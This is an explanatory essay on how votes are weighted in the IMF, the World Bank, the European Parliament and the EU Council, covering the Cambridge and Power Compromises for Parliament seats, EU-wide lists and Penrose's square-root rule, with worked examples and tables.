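In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes India and China, again called for reform, according to The Straits Times' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*. The IMF's steering committee met in Bangkok in October, and its chair's statement called for more support for countries hurt by wars and high energy prices, The Straits Times reported in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence'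 risks*. A few days later, The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported that the IMF was exploring a formula that could increase Ethiopia's share. The G-24, a coalition of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

The World Bank has made more progress than the IMF on calculating shares, but no more on reallocating votes. Its 2025 Shareholding Review compared members' actual shares with the formula and found 45 members under-represented and 144 over-represented, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). Schwartzberg's plan for the General Assembly would also have produced many more losers than gainers, but at the Bank the number of losers matters less than their votes, and the 45 under-represented members already held 47.5% of the shares.

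The World Bank's executive directors looked at 17 simulations, some of which gave new shares to under-represented members while protecting the smallest poor ones. Issuing new shares to shift the balance would have needed 75% of the votes, and raising basic votes would have needed 85%. Neither had enough support. The 2020 review had also ended without enough support to issue new shares.

One simulation raised basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total. On the April 2026 figures, this would have increased the low-income group's share from 2.0% to about 2.3%, while the United States would have kept about 15.6% and its veto. Governments could not agree even on this, which suggests that the veto is not the only obstacle. Some members opposed any adjustment.

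The directors agreed on measures to give borrowers more of a hearing, including a working group on low-income countries and more training for board officials, but these do not change any votes. Proposals for another African seat on the board and for a double majority to appoint the bank's president failed to win enough support.

### The argument from financial contribution

The usual case for weighting by money resembles the case for shareholder control of a company. Members provide the capital for loans and bear the losses if borrowers fail to repay. If borrowers had most of the votes, they could approve large loans to themselves on easy terms while others carried the risk. The World Bank's agreed principles say that shareholding brings "both rights and responsibilities" and stress the financial soundness on which its AAA credit rating depends. The Diriyah Principles contain similar language.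 One proposal for an international AI project would also weight votes by investment.

Contributors can also take their money elsewhere. Unlike the General Assembly, a lending institution needs capital to lend, so an equal vote that drove away the largest contributors would leave the poorest members with an equal say over very little money. China provides some evidence that votes affect where governments put their money. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024 without a matching rise in its votes. China's dissatisfaction with this is widely thought to have contributed to its creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. But China remained a member of the IMF and the World Bank, so a government that dislikes its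 voting share may build an alternative without leaving.

This argument justifies giving some weight to money, but it does not justify the present shares. An IMF member cannot get more votes just by paying more, because the other members must first agree to raise its quota. China has increased its contributions where doing so brought little or no voting power. According to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, its funding for development banks reached $3 billion in 2024, and its total funding for multilateral development institutions had grown tenfold since 2010. US and other Western officials have slowed changes that would give China more votes, arguing that members do not agree on a realignment and that China lacks transparency. These may be good reasons, but they are not about who bears the financial risk. The United States has let its own share fall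 below its share of world GDP, which reduced its financial commitment, while making sure it kept its veto.

Critics reply that borrowers have more at stake than contributors. The IMF usually attaches conditions to its loans, such as higher taxes or lower public spending. People in the borrowing country may lose jobs or public services under a bad programme, while taxpayers in a large contributing country may never notice it. Yet according to Colodenco and colleagues, the countries most likely to borrow tend to have small IMF quotas, which limit both their influence and their access to loans. Borrowers also help to pay for the institutions, since the World Bank covers administrative expenses with the interest it earns on loans.

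This reply also has a practical side. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that developing countries may be less willing to ask for help or follow advice if they see the institutions as dominated by the West. Control by contributors can then make the lending less effective, which hurts the contributors too.

However, the principle that the people most affected by a decision should have the most say does not support weighting votes by population. A loan to Argentina affects Argentines far more than Indians, yet weighting by population would give most of the additional votes to people with no part in the loan. The borrowers' argument better supports requiring the consent of both contributors and borrowers, or giving extra votes to countries likely to borrow.

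The conflict arises partly because a country's IMF quota helps determine both its votes and its access to loans. A poor country needs access to large loans because it has little money, and it has few votes for the same reason. Colodenco and colleagues suggest separating votes on governance from access to loans, so that a country's access could depend on its income and vulnerability even if its votes still depended on its economic weight.

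## The European Parliament: degressive proportionality

Unlike the IMF and the World Bank, the European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber, uses population directly to distribute votes, but it gives larger countries fewer seats per inhabitant than smaller ones. The Parliament passes most EU laws jointly with the Council of the EU, where governments vote, so its seat distribution affects rules that bind about 450 million people.

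Voters in each of the 27 member states elect their own country's members of the Parliament (MEPs). MEPs sit in political groups that cross borders, so Malta's six MEPs do not vote as a national block.

### The treaty rule

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires that "representation of citizens shall be degressively proportional". It also gives every state between six and 96 seats and limits the whole Parliament to 751. The treaty does not define *degressive proportionality*. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, adopted a definition in 2013 and repeated it in 2018 and 2023, as Pukelsheim and Grimmett explain in *Power Compromise* (2024).

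Take two states with populations p and q, where p is larger, and let s and t be their seats. The allocation is degressively proportional if

s ≥ t and p/s > q/t

Between any two member states, the larger must have at least as many seats as the smaller, and each of its seats must represent more people. The second condition applies to seat numbers before rounding, because rounding to whole seats can leave the larger of two similarly sized states with fewer people per seat.

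For the 2024–2029 term, the Parliament has 720 seats. The table gives their distribution, with the 2022 populations that the negotiators used.

| Member state | Population (millions) | Seats | Inhabitants per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.20 | 96 | 866,701 |
| France | 67.84 | 81 | 837,563 |
| Italy | 59.61 | 76 | 784,305 |
| Spain | 47.43 | 61 | 777,587 |
| Poland | 37.65 | 53 | 710,457 |
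| Romania | 19.04 | 33 | 576,912 |
| Netherlands | 17.73 | 31 | 572,066 |
| Belgium | 11.63 | 22 | 528,688 |
| Czechia, Greece, Portugal, Sweden | 10.35–10.60 each | 21 each | 492,954–504,943 |
| Hungary | 9.69 | 21 | 461,381 |
| Austria | 8.97 | 20 | 448,375 |
| Bulgaria | 6.84 | 17 | 402,290 |
| Denmark | 5.86 | 15 | 390,978 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 15 | 369,416 |
| Slovakia | 5.43 | 15 | 362,314 |
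| Ireland | 5.06 | 14 | 361,429 |
| Croatia | 3.86 | 12 | 321,859 |
| Lithuania | 2.81 | 11 | 255,091 |
| Slovenia | 2.11 | 9 | 234,131 |
| Latvia | 1.88 | 9 | 208,417 |
| Estonia | 1.33 | 7 | 190,257 |
| Cyprus | 0.90 | 6 | 150,783 |
| Luxembourg | 0.64 | 6 | 107,275 |
| Malta | 0.52 | 6 | 86,829 |

The number of inhabitants per seat falls with each row of the table, so this allocation meets the definition even after rounding. Each seat represents 866,701 people in Germany and 86,829 in Malta, which gives a Maltese about ten times the weight of a German. If each state had one vote, the ratio would be 160. The five largest states have 66% of the people and 51% of the seats, and each of the other 22 has more seats than it would if seats were proportional to population.

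If seats were proportional to population raised to some power, comparing Germany with Malta would give an exponent of about 0.55. The formula in *National Representation in International Organizations* predicts 0.60 for 27 members, 720 seats and 447.5 million people. But no single exponent fits all members. It is about 0.47 between Malta and Romania and about 0.72 between Romania and Germany, so seats are closer to proportional to population among the large members than among the small ones.

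### Base seats and the Cambridge Compromise

In January 2011, the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee brought a group of mathematicians and political scientists together in Cambridge to find a permanent formula. They unanimously recommended what became known as the Cambridge Compromise. Every state gets five *base seats*, plus one seat for every 754,000 inhabitants or part thereof, up to the maximum of 96:

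seats = 5 + population / 754,000, rounded up

The number 754,000 has no meaning of its own. Pukelsheim and Grimmett chose it so that the seats add up to 720. For three countries, the formula gives:

- Malta: 5 + 0.69 = 5.69, which rounds up to 6
- France: 5 + 89.98 = 94.98, which rounds up to 95
- Germany: 5 + 110.35 = 115.35, which would be 116, so the maximum reduces it to 96

Before rounding, a state with population p has 5/p + 1/754,000 seats per head. The second term is the same for every state, but the first shrinks as population grows, so the result is degressive.

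The base seats use the nation as the unit of weight. Every state receives the same number, as with basic votes at the IMF, and these seats represent each country's citizens as a body. The remaining seats use the person as the unit and are allocated by population, at the same rate in Malta as in Germany. The 135 base seats make up 19% of the Parliament, while basic votes make up 5.5% of the total at the IMF. Base seats account for 88% of Malta's unrounded entitlement and 4% of Germany's.

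The formula is easy to explain, but it fits the treaty's maximum badly. Germany would have only one more seat than France, despite having 15 million more people. Compared with the agreed allocation, 33 seats would move to different states. France would gain 14, Italy 9 and Spain 7, while 18 small and medium-sized states would lose one to three each.

### The Power Compromise

Pukelsheim and Grimmett propose a variant that shrinks large populations before it distributes seats. Each state gets four base seats, plus one seat per 28,321 "adjusted population units" or part thereof. A state's adjusted units are its population raised to the power 0.8095:

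seats = 4 + population^0.8095 / 28,321, rounded up

The calculation has four steps:

| Step | Malta | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 520,971 | 83,203,320 |
| Raise to the power 0.8095 | 42,439 | 2,578,421 |
| Divide by 28,321 | 1.50 | 91.04 |
| Add four base seats | 5.50 | 95.04 |
| Round up | 6 | 96 |

Both results match the treaty's limits because Pukelsheim and Grimmett set the parameters to produce them. Any exponent from 0.8095 to about 0.8175 would work, since adjusting the divisor to keep the total at 720 then gives Germany an entitlement between 95 and 96. Pukelsheim and Grimmett use the lowest exponent, which favours smaller states the most.

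Only seven seats would move from the agreed allocation, but persons would no longer count equally in the distribution of the remaining seats. Malta's adjusted units equal about 8% of its population and Germany's about 3%, so a Maltese has 2.6 times the weight of a German even before the base seats are added. Malta's half a million people become 42,439 adjusted units, and Pukelsheim and Grimmett admit that such units have no sensible interpretation.

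The formula also shows why the definition of degressive proportionality applies to seat numbers before rounding. After rounding, the formula gives 22 seats to a state of 10.60 million people and 20 to Hungary, which has 9.69 million. Each seat then represents about 482,000 people in the larger state and 484,000 in Hungary, although the larger state should have more people per seat. The unrounded seat numbers meet this requirement.

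### How much the rule leaves open

Any formula that gives Malta the treaty minimum of 6 seats and Germany the maximum of 96 produces the same ten-to-one ratio in seats per person between them. The choice of formula affects only the 25 states in between, and degressive proportionality allows many different allocations among them. Ramírez González (2024), in *A mathematical formula for determining the EP composition*, points out that Poland could have asked for eight extra seats. That would have given it 61, the same as Spain, which has nearly ten million more people. Each Polish seat would still have represented more people than each Romanian one, so the allocation would have remained degressively proportional.

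His own formula distributes 10% of the seats equally among the member states, 50% by population and 40% by the square root of population. Ireland, for example, gets 2.67 seats from the first share, 4.07 from the second and 7.10 from the third, for a total of 13.84, which rounds to 14. The table compares the three formulas with the agreed seats.

| State | Agreed | Cambridge Compromise | Power Compromise | Ramírez González |
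|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| France | 81 | 95 | 82 | 84 |
| Italy | 76 | 85 | 74 | 75 |
| Spain | 61 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| Poland | 53 | 55 | 52 | 53 |
| Hungary | 21 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Austria | 20 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Ireland | 14 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Malta | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ramírez González calls the size of the pots a political decision. Small states gain from a large equal pot, large states from a large population pot, and states with between 5 and 20 million people from the square root. His percentages come close to the allocations governments negotiated for every election from 2004 to 2024. The formula therefore describes what states accept well, and may be easy to adopt, but its match with past allocations gives no independent reason to think the bargains were fair. There is a welfare argument for degressive weights, which depends on how similar compatriots' opinions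 are, but none of these formulas is based on it.

### The German Constitutional Court's objection

In June 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which contains the present seat rule. According to Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, the court objected that the groups that win a narrow vote in the Parliament may have received fewer votes in the election than the groups that lose it, because seats per citizen are unequal. The court concluded that the Parliament lacks "the ability to uniformly represent the will of the people". In Müller's reading, the court inferred from this that the EU cannot become a full parliamentary democracy and that Germany must always keep a veto on key policies.

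If all 720 MEPs vote, a majority needs 361. The 22 smallest member states have 353 seats, so with eight Polish MEPs they could outvote everyone else while representing 35% of the EU's inhabitants. This is an extreme case, since MEPs rarely divide by the size of their country. The imbalance is also mild compared with the UN General Assembly, where governments representing 3.4% of humanity can carry a simple majority. Still, Müller notes that the Parliament's inequality is among the highest in any democratic parliament.

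Equal seats per inhabitant would still leave some inequality between votes, because turnout differs between countries. Where fewer people vote, each vote cast elects a larger share of an MEP. Moving from unequal seats to national vetoes is also hard to defend if the aim is equality between persons. A national veto lets a government with 0.1% of the EU's people block the rest, a much larger inequality than the one in the Parliament. The veto makes more sense as protection for each national people's self-government, which is a different principle from equal votes.

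One reply defends the inequality as a form of equality between states. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2017 that people take part in the EU both as European citizens and as members of their national peoples, and that the seats may reflect both roles. According to Müller, the legal scholar Jelena von Achenbach objected that the Parliament works through cross-border political groups and that MEPs rarely debate as defenders of national interests. The EU has a separate body, the Council, that represents states as states.

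Von Achenbach offered a different justification. Europeans mostly follow politics through national media and national parties, so MEPs have to carry arguments between their home country and the EU. They can do this only if each country's main parties, in government and in opposition, have seats. In a strictly proportional Parliament of 720, Malta would have one seat and its main opposition party would probably have none. The Parliament gave a similar reason in 2007. It also cited solidarity, by which it meant that larger states accept fewer seats so that smaller ones can have more.

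The argument from national parties is convincing for the smallest states, but it justifies a minimum rather than degressive weights throughout. If every state had at least six seats and seats otherwise followed population exactly, Germany would have about 129 seats and a Maltese would still have more than seven times the weight of a German, so the minimum alone explains most of the current gap between them. Austria, however, would have 14 seats instead of 20. That is enough to represent its main parties, so the need to represent them does not explain why an Austrian now has almost twice the weight of a German.

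### Equal votes through EU-wide lists

Müller accepts unequal national seats and tries to remove their effect on the balance between parties. He would add a second group of seats, filled from lists of candidates that each European party (an alliance of like-minded national parties) presents to voters throughout the EU. The method, *proportional completion*, has these steps:

1. Each country fills its national seats as it does now.
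2. The seats won by national parties outside any European party are set aside, and the European parties divide the rest of the Parliament in proportion to their EU-wide votes.
3. Each European party subtracts the national seats it has already won from its total and fills the remainder from its EU-wide list.

A party that has won more national seats than its total keeps the surplus but gets no EU-wide seats. The other parties' totals shrink slightly to offset the surplus.

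In Müller's example, a Parliament has 180 national and 20 EU-wide seats, and unaffiliated parties win 15 of the national ones, which leaves 185 seats for the European parties. Party A wins 35% of the vote but only 56 national seats, while party B wins 33% and 60 seats, because it does better in small countries. Party A's vote share entitles it to 35% of the 185 seats, or 65, so it gets nine of the EU-wide seats. Party B is entitled to 61 and gets one, so party A finishes ahead, as it did in the vote.

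The Parliament proposed 28 EU-wide seats in 2022, but as a separate contest that would not correct the national results. In the example, dividing the 20 EU-wide seats separately gives both parties seven more, and B stays ahead by 67 to 63. There must also be enough EU-wide seats to correct the national results. With only seven, B would keep its surplus and win by 60 to 59. Müller estimates from the 2014 and 2019 election results that a 751-seat Parliament would need between 75 and 100 EU-wide seats.

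This meets the court's objection about narrow votes between political groups, provided that MEPs vote with their groups. If they split by country, as they might over farm subsidies, the inequality would grow, because Müller would combine his method with national seats based on the square root of population, keeping the minimum of six. Germany would fall from 96 national seats to 68. On his more recent population figures, Malta's seats per person would rise from 9.7 times Germany's to 13.7 times.

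The unit of weight also changes slightly, from inhabitants to people who vote. A country with high turnout would have more influence over the balance between parties than one of the same size with low turnout. Supporters of parties that don't belong to a European party would get no correction, although Müller expects this to encourage those parties to join one.

### The request for a permanent method

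The number of seats each country gets still depends on negotiation. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed 716 seats in total and rejected amendments that would have given Belgium 22 and France 83, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716 seat chamber for 2024 2029 legislature*. The European Council settled on 720 that September, with 22 for Belgium and 81 for France.

In its decision, it also asked the Parliament to propose an objective, fair, durable and transparent method by the end of 2026, according to an amendment in Parltrack's *70 Amendments of Charles GOERENS related to 2023/2104(INL)*. In January 2024, Collado Jiménez and Nienaß submitted a draft, *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* (2024), to the constitutional affairs committee. Agence Europe reported that they wanted to agree on criteria first and suggested no concrete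 formula. Some amendments included praise for the Power Compromise, but the file was still awaiting a committee decision in January 2025, according to Parltrack's *2023/2104(INL) Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*.

By then, voters had elected a new Parliament. In October 2024, the committee assigned a new report on the subject to the centre-right European People's Party (European Parliament minutes, 2024). The committee's chair, Sven Simon, told EUobserver that he expected significant debate because some countries would gain seats and others would lose them (*AFCO*, 2024). The committee's roll-call votes from November 2025 to 18 March 2026, published by the European Parliament, include none on a seat method. As of early October 2026, the deadline is nearly three months away, and it is doubtful that the Parliament will meet it.

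The European Council decides on the Parliament's composition unanimously, as Pukelsheim notes, so any of the 18 states that would lose seats under the Cambridge Compromise could block it. Under the Power Compromise, six states would lose seats. Italy would lose two and the others one each. The Power Compromise's chances of adoption may depend more on how close it is to the existing bargain than on its mathematics.

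### What enlargement would do

New members make the problem harder because the Parliament is only 31 seats below its limit of 751. Subotić and Dimitrov estimate in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026) that the six Western Balkan countries would have about 62 seats if they joined during the current term. Serbia would have 17, Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina 11 each, North Macedonia 9, Kosovo 8 and Montenegro 6. Ramírez González's formula gives Ukraine 56 and Moldova 10.

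Countries that join in the middle of a term can push the Parliament above its seat limit until the next election. By Ramírez González's figures, the five Balkan states other than Kosovo would bring the Parliament to 771 seats if they joined in 2028. The limit applies again after the election. Adding all eight countries' estimated seats to the present 720 gives about 848, so existing member states would have to give up nearly 100 seats, or the newcomers would have to accept fewer.

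Governments could instead raise the limit or lower the minimum of six, but either would require a treaty change. Müller advises against both, since the Parliament is already very large and a lower minimum would leave some national parties without seats. If neither number changes, most of the seats for new members have to come from larger states, and weight per head becomes more unequal. With 35 members (the present 27 and every candidate except Turkey), the share of seats that depart from strict proportionality under the Cambridge Compromise would rise from 10.8% to 16.9%. With 40, including Turkey and Iceland, a person in Iceland, the smallest state, would have 18 times the weight of a person in the largest, because Iceland's 382,000 people would have six seats.

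How many seats large states lose depends heavily on the formula. Müller's square-root rule would leave Germany with 56 national seats in a Parliament of 35 member states. Under the Power Compromise, enlargement could make the exponent unnecessary. Pukelsheim and Grimmett calculate that if Ukraine joined and Britain returned, no state would be large enough to reach 96 seats. The exponent would then rise to 1, and all seats beyond the base seats would again be allocated in proportion to population.

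## The EU Council and Penrose's square-root rule

In the Council of the EU, each government sends one minister, who casts the country's whole weight for or against a proposal. Penrose's *square-root rule* of 1946 is meant to give every citizen an equal say in such a two-tier vote by making each country's influence proportional to the square root of its population.

Penrose proposed the rule for the UN General Assembly. He was one of many people who hoped that the UN would grow into a kind of world government, according to *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007). The Cold War ended that hope, and most researchers forgot his theory. The American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered its basic idea in 1965, and academics began to apply it to the Council in the late 1990s.

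### The chance that one vote decides

Suppose n people vote yes or no on a proposal, the majority wins, and each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. Penrose measured a voter's influence as the probability P that their vote decides the result.

If n is odd, a vote decides the result only when the other n − 1 votes split evenly. With three voters, the other two can vote yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Two of these four cases are ties, so P is 1/2. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, of which six are ties, so P is 6/16, or 0.375.

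Adding two voters to an electorate of n always multiplies P by n/(n + 1). Going from three voters to five, for example, gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. The pattern becomes clear from the quantity nP². Adding two voters multiplies it by

n(n + 2) / (n + 1)² = 1 − 1/(n + 1)²

This factor quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The value of nP² therefore falls from 0.75 with three voters to 0.70 with five and 0.640 with 101, and then hardly changes. It settles at 2/π, or about 0.637. Solving nP² = 2/π for P gives

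P ≈ √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.8/√n

With 101 voters, the exact chance is 0.0796 and the formula gives 0.0794. For large electorates, the formula also holds when n is even. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* reaches the same result with Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for large factorials.

P shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the results of many coin tosses cluster around an even split. The gap between yes and no votes is typically around √n, so a tie is one of roughly √n likely results. Quadrupling the electorate only doubles the typical gap, which halves the chance of a tie.

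### Two countries of very different size

In a country with a million voters, each voter has a chance of about 1 in 1,250 of deciding the national vote. In a country with 100 million voters, the chance is about 1 in 12,500. A hundredfold increase in the number of voters therefore reduces each voter's influence at home only tenfold.

A citizen decides a two-tier vote only if their ballot decides the national vote and their country's delegate then decides the vote among countries. If countries vote independently, the chance of both happening is the product of the two chances. The larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times the influence of the other delegate to make up for each voter's weaker position at home.

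| Rule for delegates' influence | Larger country's delegate, relative to the smaller's | Citizen of the larger country, relative to one of the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1/10 |
| Square root of population | 10 | 1 |
| Proportional to population | 100 | 10 |

By this measure, giving the two delegates equal influence is as unfair as giving them influence in proportion to population. The errors are the same size but in opposite directions. This gives a reason to choose the square root, which until now was only the midpoint between counting states and counting persons.

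A second argument leads to the same weights. When a minister follows the majority at home, supporters and opponents of that vote partly cancel out, leaving a margin that averages √(2n/π) people if all n inhabitants vote at random. For Germany's 83.6 million inhabitants, that is about 7,300 people, and for Malta's 549,000 it is about 590. Germany has 152 times as many people as Malta, but its average margin is only 12 times as large, which is the ratio of the square roots of their populations.

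Grimmett's *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) shows that these arguments are closely connected. If voters are independent, the average margin equals the number of voters times each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. But compatriots' opinions are not independent, so real national majorities tend to be far larger than 7,300 among 83.6 million people. This dependence can change which weights are best.

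### Why square-root weights are not enough

Penrose's rule is about influence, but a treaty can only assign weights, and a country's weight can differ greatly from its influence. From 1958 to 1973, the Council's six members had 17 votes: four each for France, West Germany and Italy, two each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and one for Luxembourg. A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, needed 12 votes. The five members other than Luxembourg all had even numbers of votes, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide whether such a proposal passed.

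The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* measures a country's influence as the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which the country's own vote changes the result. Luxembourg's index was zero on Commission proposals, although the country had 6% of the votes, far more than its share of the population.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* describes a union of one state with 80 million people and eight states with 10 million each. The large state has eight times the population of each small one, so it should have √8, or 2.83, times the influence. From the point of view of any one state, the other eight can vote in 256 ways. Counting the cases in which its vote is decisive gives these results:

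| Weights | Threshold | Large state decides | Each small state decides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Just over 50% | 255 of 256 | 1 of 256 | 255 |
| Square root | Just over 50% | 182 of 256 | 42 of 256 | 4.3 |
| Square root | 68.5% | 92 of 256 | 36 of 256 | 2.6 |

Weights proportional to population give the large state half of all votes, so it wins whenever at least one small state agrees with it. Square-root weights greatly reduce its advantage, but at a threshold of just over half, it still has 4.3 times the influence of a small state. Raising the threshold to 68.5% lowers the ratio to 2.6, close to the target.

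### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, looked for the threshold at which every country's share of influence matches its share of the weight. They gave the 25 countries then in the EU square-root weights and calculated their influence at different thresholds. At about 62%, the two shares almost matched for all 25 countries. They also found such a threshold for each of a hundred fictitious unions with random populations.

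The press named the proposal the *Jagiellonian Compromise*, after the two researchers' university in Kraków. It has only two rules:

1. Each country's weight is the square root of its population.
2. A proposal passes if the countries in favour have more than a certain share of the total weight, given by

threshold = ½ × (1 + √(total population) / sum of the square roots of the countries' populations)

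Grimmett's figures give today's 27 members a total population of about 446 million. With populations in millions, the square root of the total is 21.1, and the countries' square roots add up to 90.9. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.232, so the threshold is ½ × (1 + 0.232), or 61.6%. The 27 members of 2010, which included Britain but not Croatia, had almost exactly the same threshold.

If countries vote at random, the combined weight of the yes votes roughly follows a bell curve centred on half the total weight. The formula relies on this approximation. A country decides the result when the others' yes votes fall short of the threshold by less than its own weight. Its influence is therefore the area under the others' bell curve over a strip just below the threshold, as wide as its weight.

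For this area to be proportional to the width of the strip, the curve must be nearly straight there. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre. With square-root weights, one standard deviation is half the square root of the total population, and adding that to half the total weight gives the formula. Only about 16% of proposals would pass in random voting, because that is the share of a bell curve's area more than one standard deviation above its centre.

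The match is good with 27 countries but can be poor with only a few. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives an example with four countries, the smallest of which has nearly 10% of the weight but no influence when the threshold is 60%. He also calculated the best threshold exactly for the EU in 2007, using all 134 million possible combinations of votes, and got 61.50%, very close to what the formula gives.

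The threshold depends more on the number of members than on their exact populations. Averaging over random populations for M countries gives an even simpler formula, ½ + 1/√(πM), which sets the threshold at 60.9% for 27 members and 59.5% for 35. Enlargement would therefore require a new calculation but no new negotiation, unlike in the European Parliament.

### How much the exact threshold matters

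Grimmett compared the Jagiellonian threshold with a simple majority for today's 27 members, using square-root weights in both calculations. The last two columns give the probability that a country's vote is decisive when the others vote at random.

| Country | Share of weight | Share of influence at 50% | Share of influence at 61.6% | Chance of deciding at 50% | Chance of deciding at 61.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
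| Germany | 9.96% | 10.41% | 9.94% | 35.7% | 21.1% |
| Poland | 6.78% | 6.80% | 6.79% | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Netherlands | 4.57% | 4.51% | 4.57% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Malta | 0.73% | 0.71% | 0.72% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

With a simple majority, a German would have about 7% more influence than a Maltese. The Jagiellonian threshold removes nearly all of this difference, but it reduces everyone's influence by about two-fifths, because a higher threshold makes close votes less common. This loss is large compared with the small inequality that the threshold corrects. The differences between citizens are much larger under the double majority that the EU actually uses.

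The second argument for square-root weights also favours a lower threshold. If voters are independent and countries are large, square-root weights with a threshold of 50% minimise the average number of people whose side loses. Machover notes that with a higher threshold, the Council's decisions go against the majority of EU citizens more often.

Governments have other reasons to want a high threshold. They value the power to block, and a union of states may want to make it hard to overrule its members. When Machover wrote, the four largest countries insisted on being able to block proposals together. With square-root weights, that would have required a threshold of about 67%. Machover considers 61.6% ideal but advises supporters of the rule not to insist on it, because any threshold between about 55% and 69% would work nearly as well and few politicians would understand the formula's justification.

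This advice seems sound because the case for square-root weights does not depend on the exact threshold, and governments could reject the 61.6% threshold without also rejecting the weights.

### Poland's campaign and the double majority

In 2000, during negotiations on the Treaty of Nice, Sweden proposed voting weights close to the square root of each country's population. It presented them as a convenient form of the degressive weights that the Council already used, not as a way to give citizens equal influence. The proposed threshold of 71.57% was too high for countries' influence to match their weights closely.

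Most governments rejected the Swedish plan. Under the Treaty of Nice, the four largest countries had 29 votes each, while Spain and Poland had 27 each. When the EU had 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of the states. Any government could also demand a check that the countries in favour had at least 62% of the EU's population. Kurth calculates that only 2.0% of possible combinations of countries could pass a proposal under these rules.

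The EU's draft constitution, which governments signed in 2004, would have replaced the weighted votes with a double majority. Voters in France and the Netherlands rejected the constitution in 2005, but governments wanted to keep its voting rule in a new treaty. At a summit in Brussels in June 2007, Poland pressed for the Jagiellonian Compromise instead. The proposal won little support beyond some sympathy from the Czech Republic, and the summit kept the double majority for what became the Treaty of Lisbon.

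Poland had less than half of Germany's population but nearly as many votes under the Treaty of Nice. The double majority would give Germany twice Poland's influence, while the square root would give Germany about one and a half times as much. Poland did even better under the existing rules, so the square root was its fallback. Poland's self-interest explains why it made the proposal but has no bearing on whether the proposal was fair.

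The double majority has applied since November 2014, although members could ask for the old rules until 2017. A proposal from the Commission passes if it has the support of:

- at least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of the present 27, and
- states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

A *blocking-minority clause* requires at least four states to oppose a proposal before it can fail on population grounds. If only three are against, the proposal passes even if the states in favour have less than 65% of the people. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, so without this clause they could block any proposal by themselves. For most proposals that do not come from the Commission, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27. Some subjects, including taxation and most foreign policy, still require unanimity.

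The two tests protect different groups. The 13 smallest states have less than 10% of the EU's people, but they can block a proposal because only 14 states are left to support it. Germany, France, Italy and Spain can block one because the other 23 states have only 42% of the population.

According to Grimmett, members of the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee have argued that any strategic reform of how the Parliament's seats are allocated should be accompanied by a review of voting in the Council. Linking the two would give the square-root rule another chance of adoption, but it would also make it harder to agree on a permanent method for allocating seats.

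### Who gains and who loses

Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated each country's share of influence under both systems for a Council of 27 that included Britain but not Croatia. They used 2003 populations and the constitution's double majority, which the Treaty of Lisbon kept. The last column divides the first share by the second to compare a citizen's influence under the double majority with the equal influence that the square-root rule aims at.

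| Country | Population (millions) | Influence, double majority | Influence, square root | Citizen's influence under the double majority (equal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.5 | 11.87% | 9.54% | 1.24 |
| France | 59.6 | 8.74% | 8.12% | 1.08 |
| Italy | 57.3 | 8.44% | 7.96% | 1.06 |
| Spain | 41.6 | 6.37% | 6.79% | 0.94 |
| Poland | 38.2 | 5.89% | 6.50% | 0.91 |
| Romania | 21.8 | 4.22% | 4.91% | 0.86 |
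| Netherlands | 16.2 | 3.51% | 4.22% | 0.83 |
| Greece | 11.0 | 2.88% | 3.49% | 0.83 |
| Sweden | 8.9 | 2.63% | 3.14% | 0.84 |
| Ireland | 4.0 | 2.02% | 2.09% | 0.97 |
| Latvia | 2.3 | 1.82% | 1.61% | 1.13 |
| Luxembourg | 0.45 | 1.59% | 0.70% | 2.3 |
| Malta | 0.40 | 1.58% | 0.66% | 2.4 |

The double majority favours the largest countries because one test counts population, and the smallest because the other counts states. The countries in between, from Spain to Ireland, lose influence to both groups. Those with about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, would gain the most from the square-root rule. By Penrose's measure, a Maltese citizen has nearly three times as much influence under the double majority as a Greek citizen, and a German citizen has one and a half times as much.

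A double majority has separate tests for states and persons, but it is a less fair compromise between them than it looks. The population test assigns each country's whole population to one minister, so it does not treat persons equally if that population is divided. Penrose made a related point in 1952, writing that requiring both a vote by population and a vote by country would tend to favour large countries.

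The double majority also makes it somewhat harder to pass proposals. Kurth calculates that 12.8% of all combinations of countries could pass one, compared with 16.4% under the Jagiellonian Compromise. If the square-root system also required 15 of the 27 states to agree, and its threshold were raised to the level at which influence best matches weight, only 5.7% of combinations could pass a proposal.

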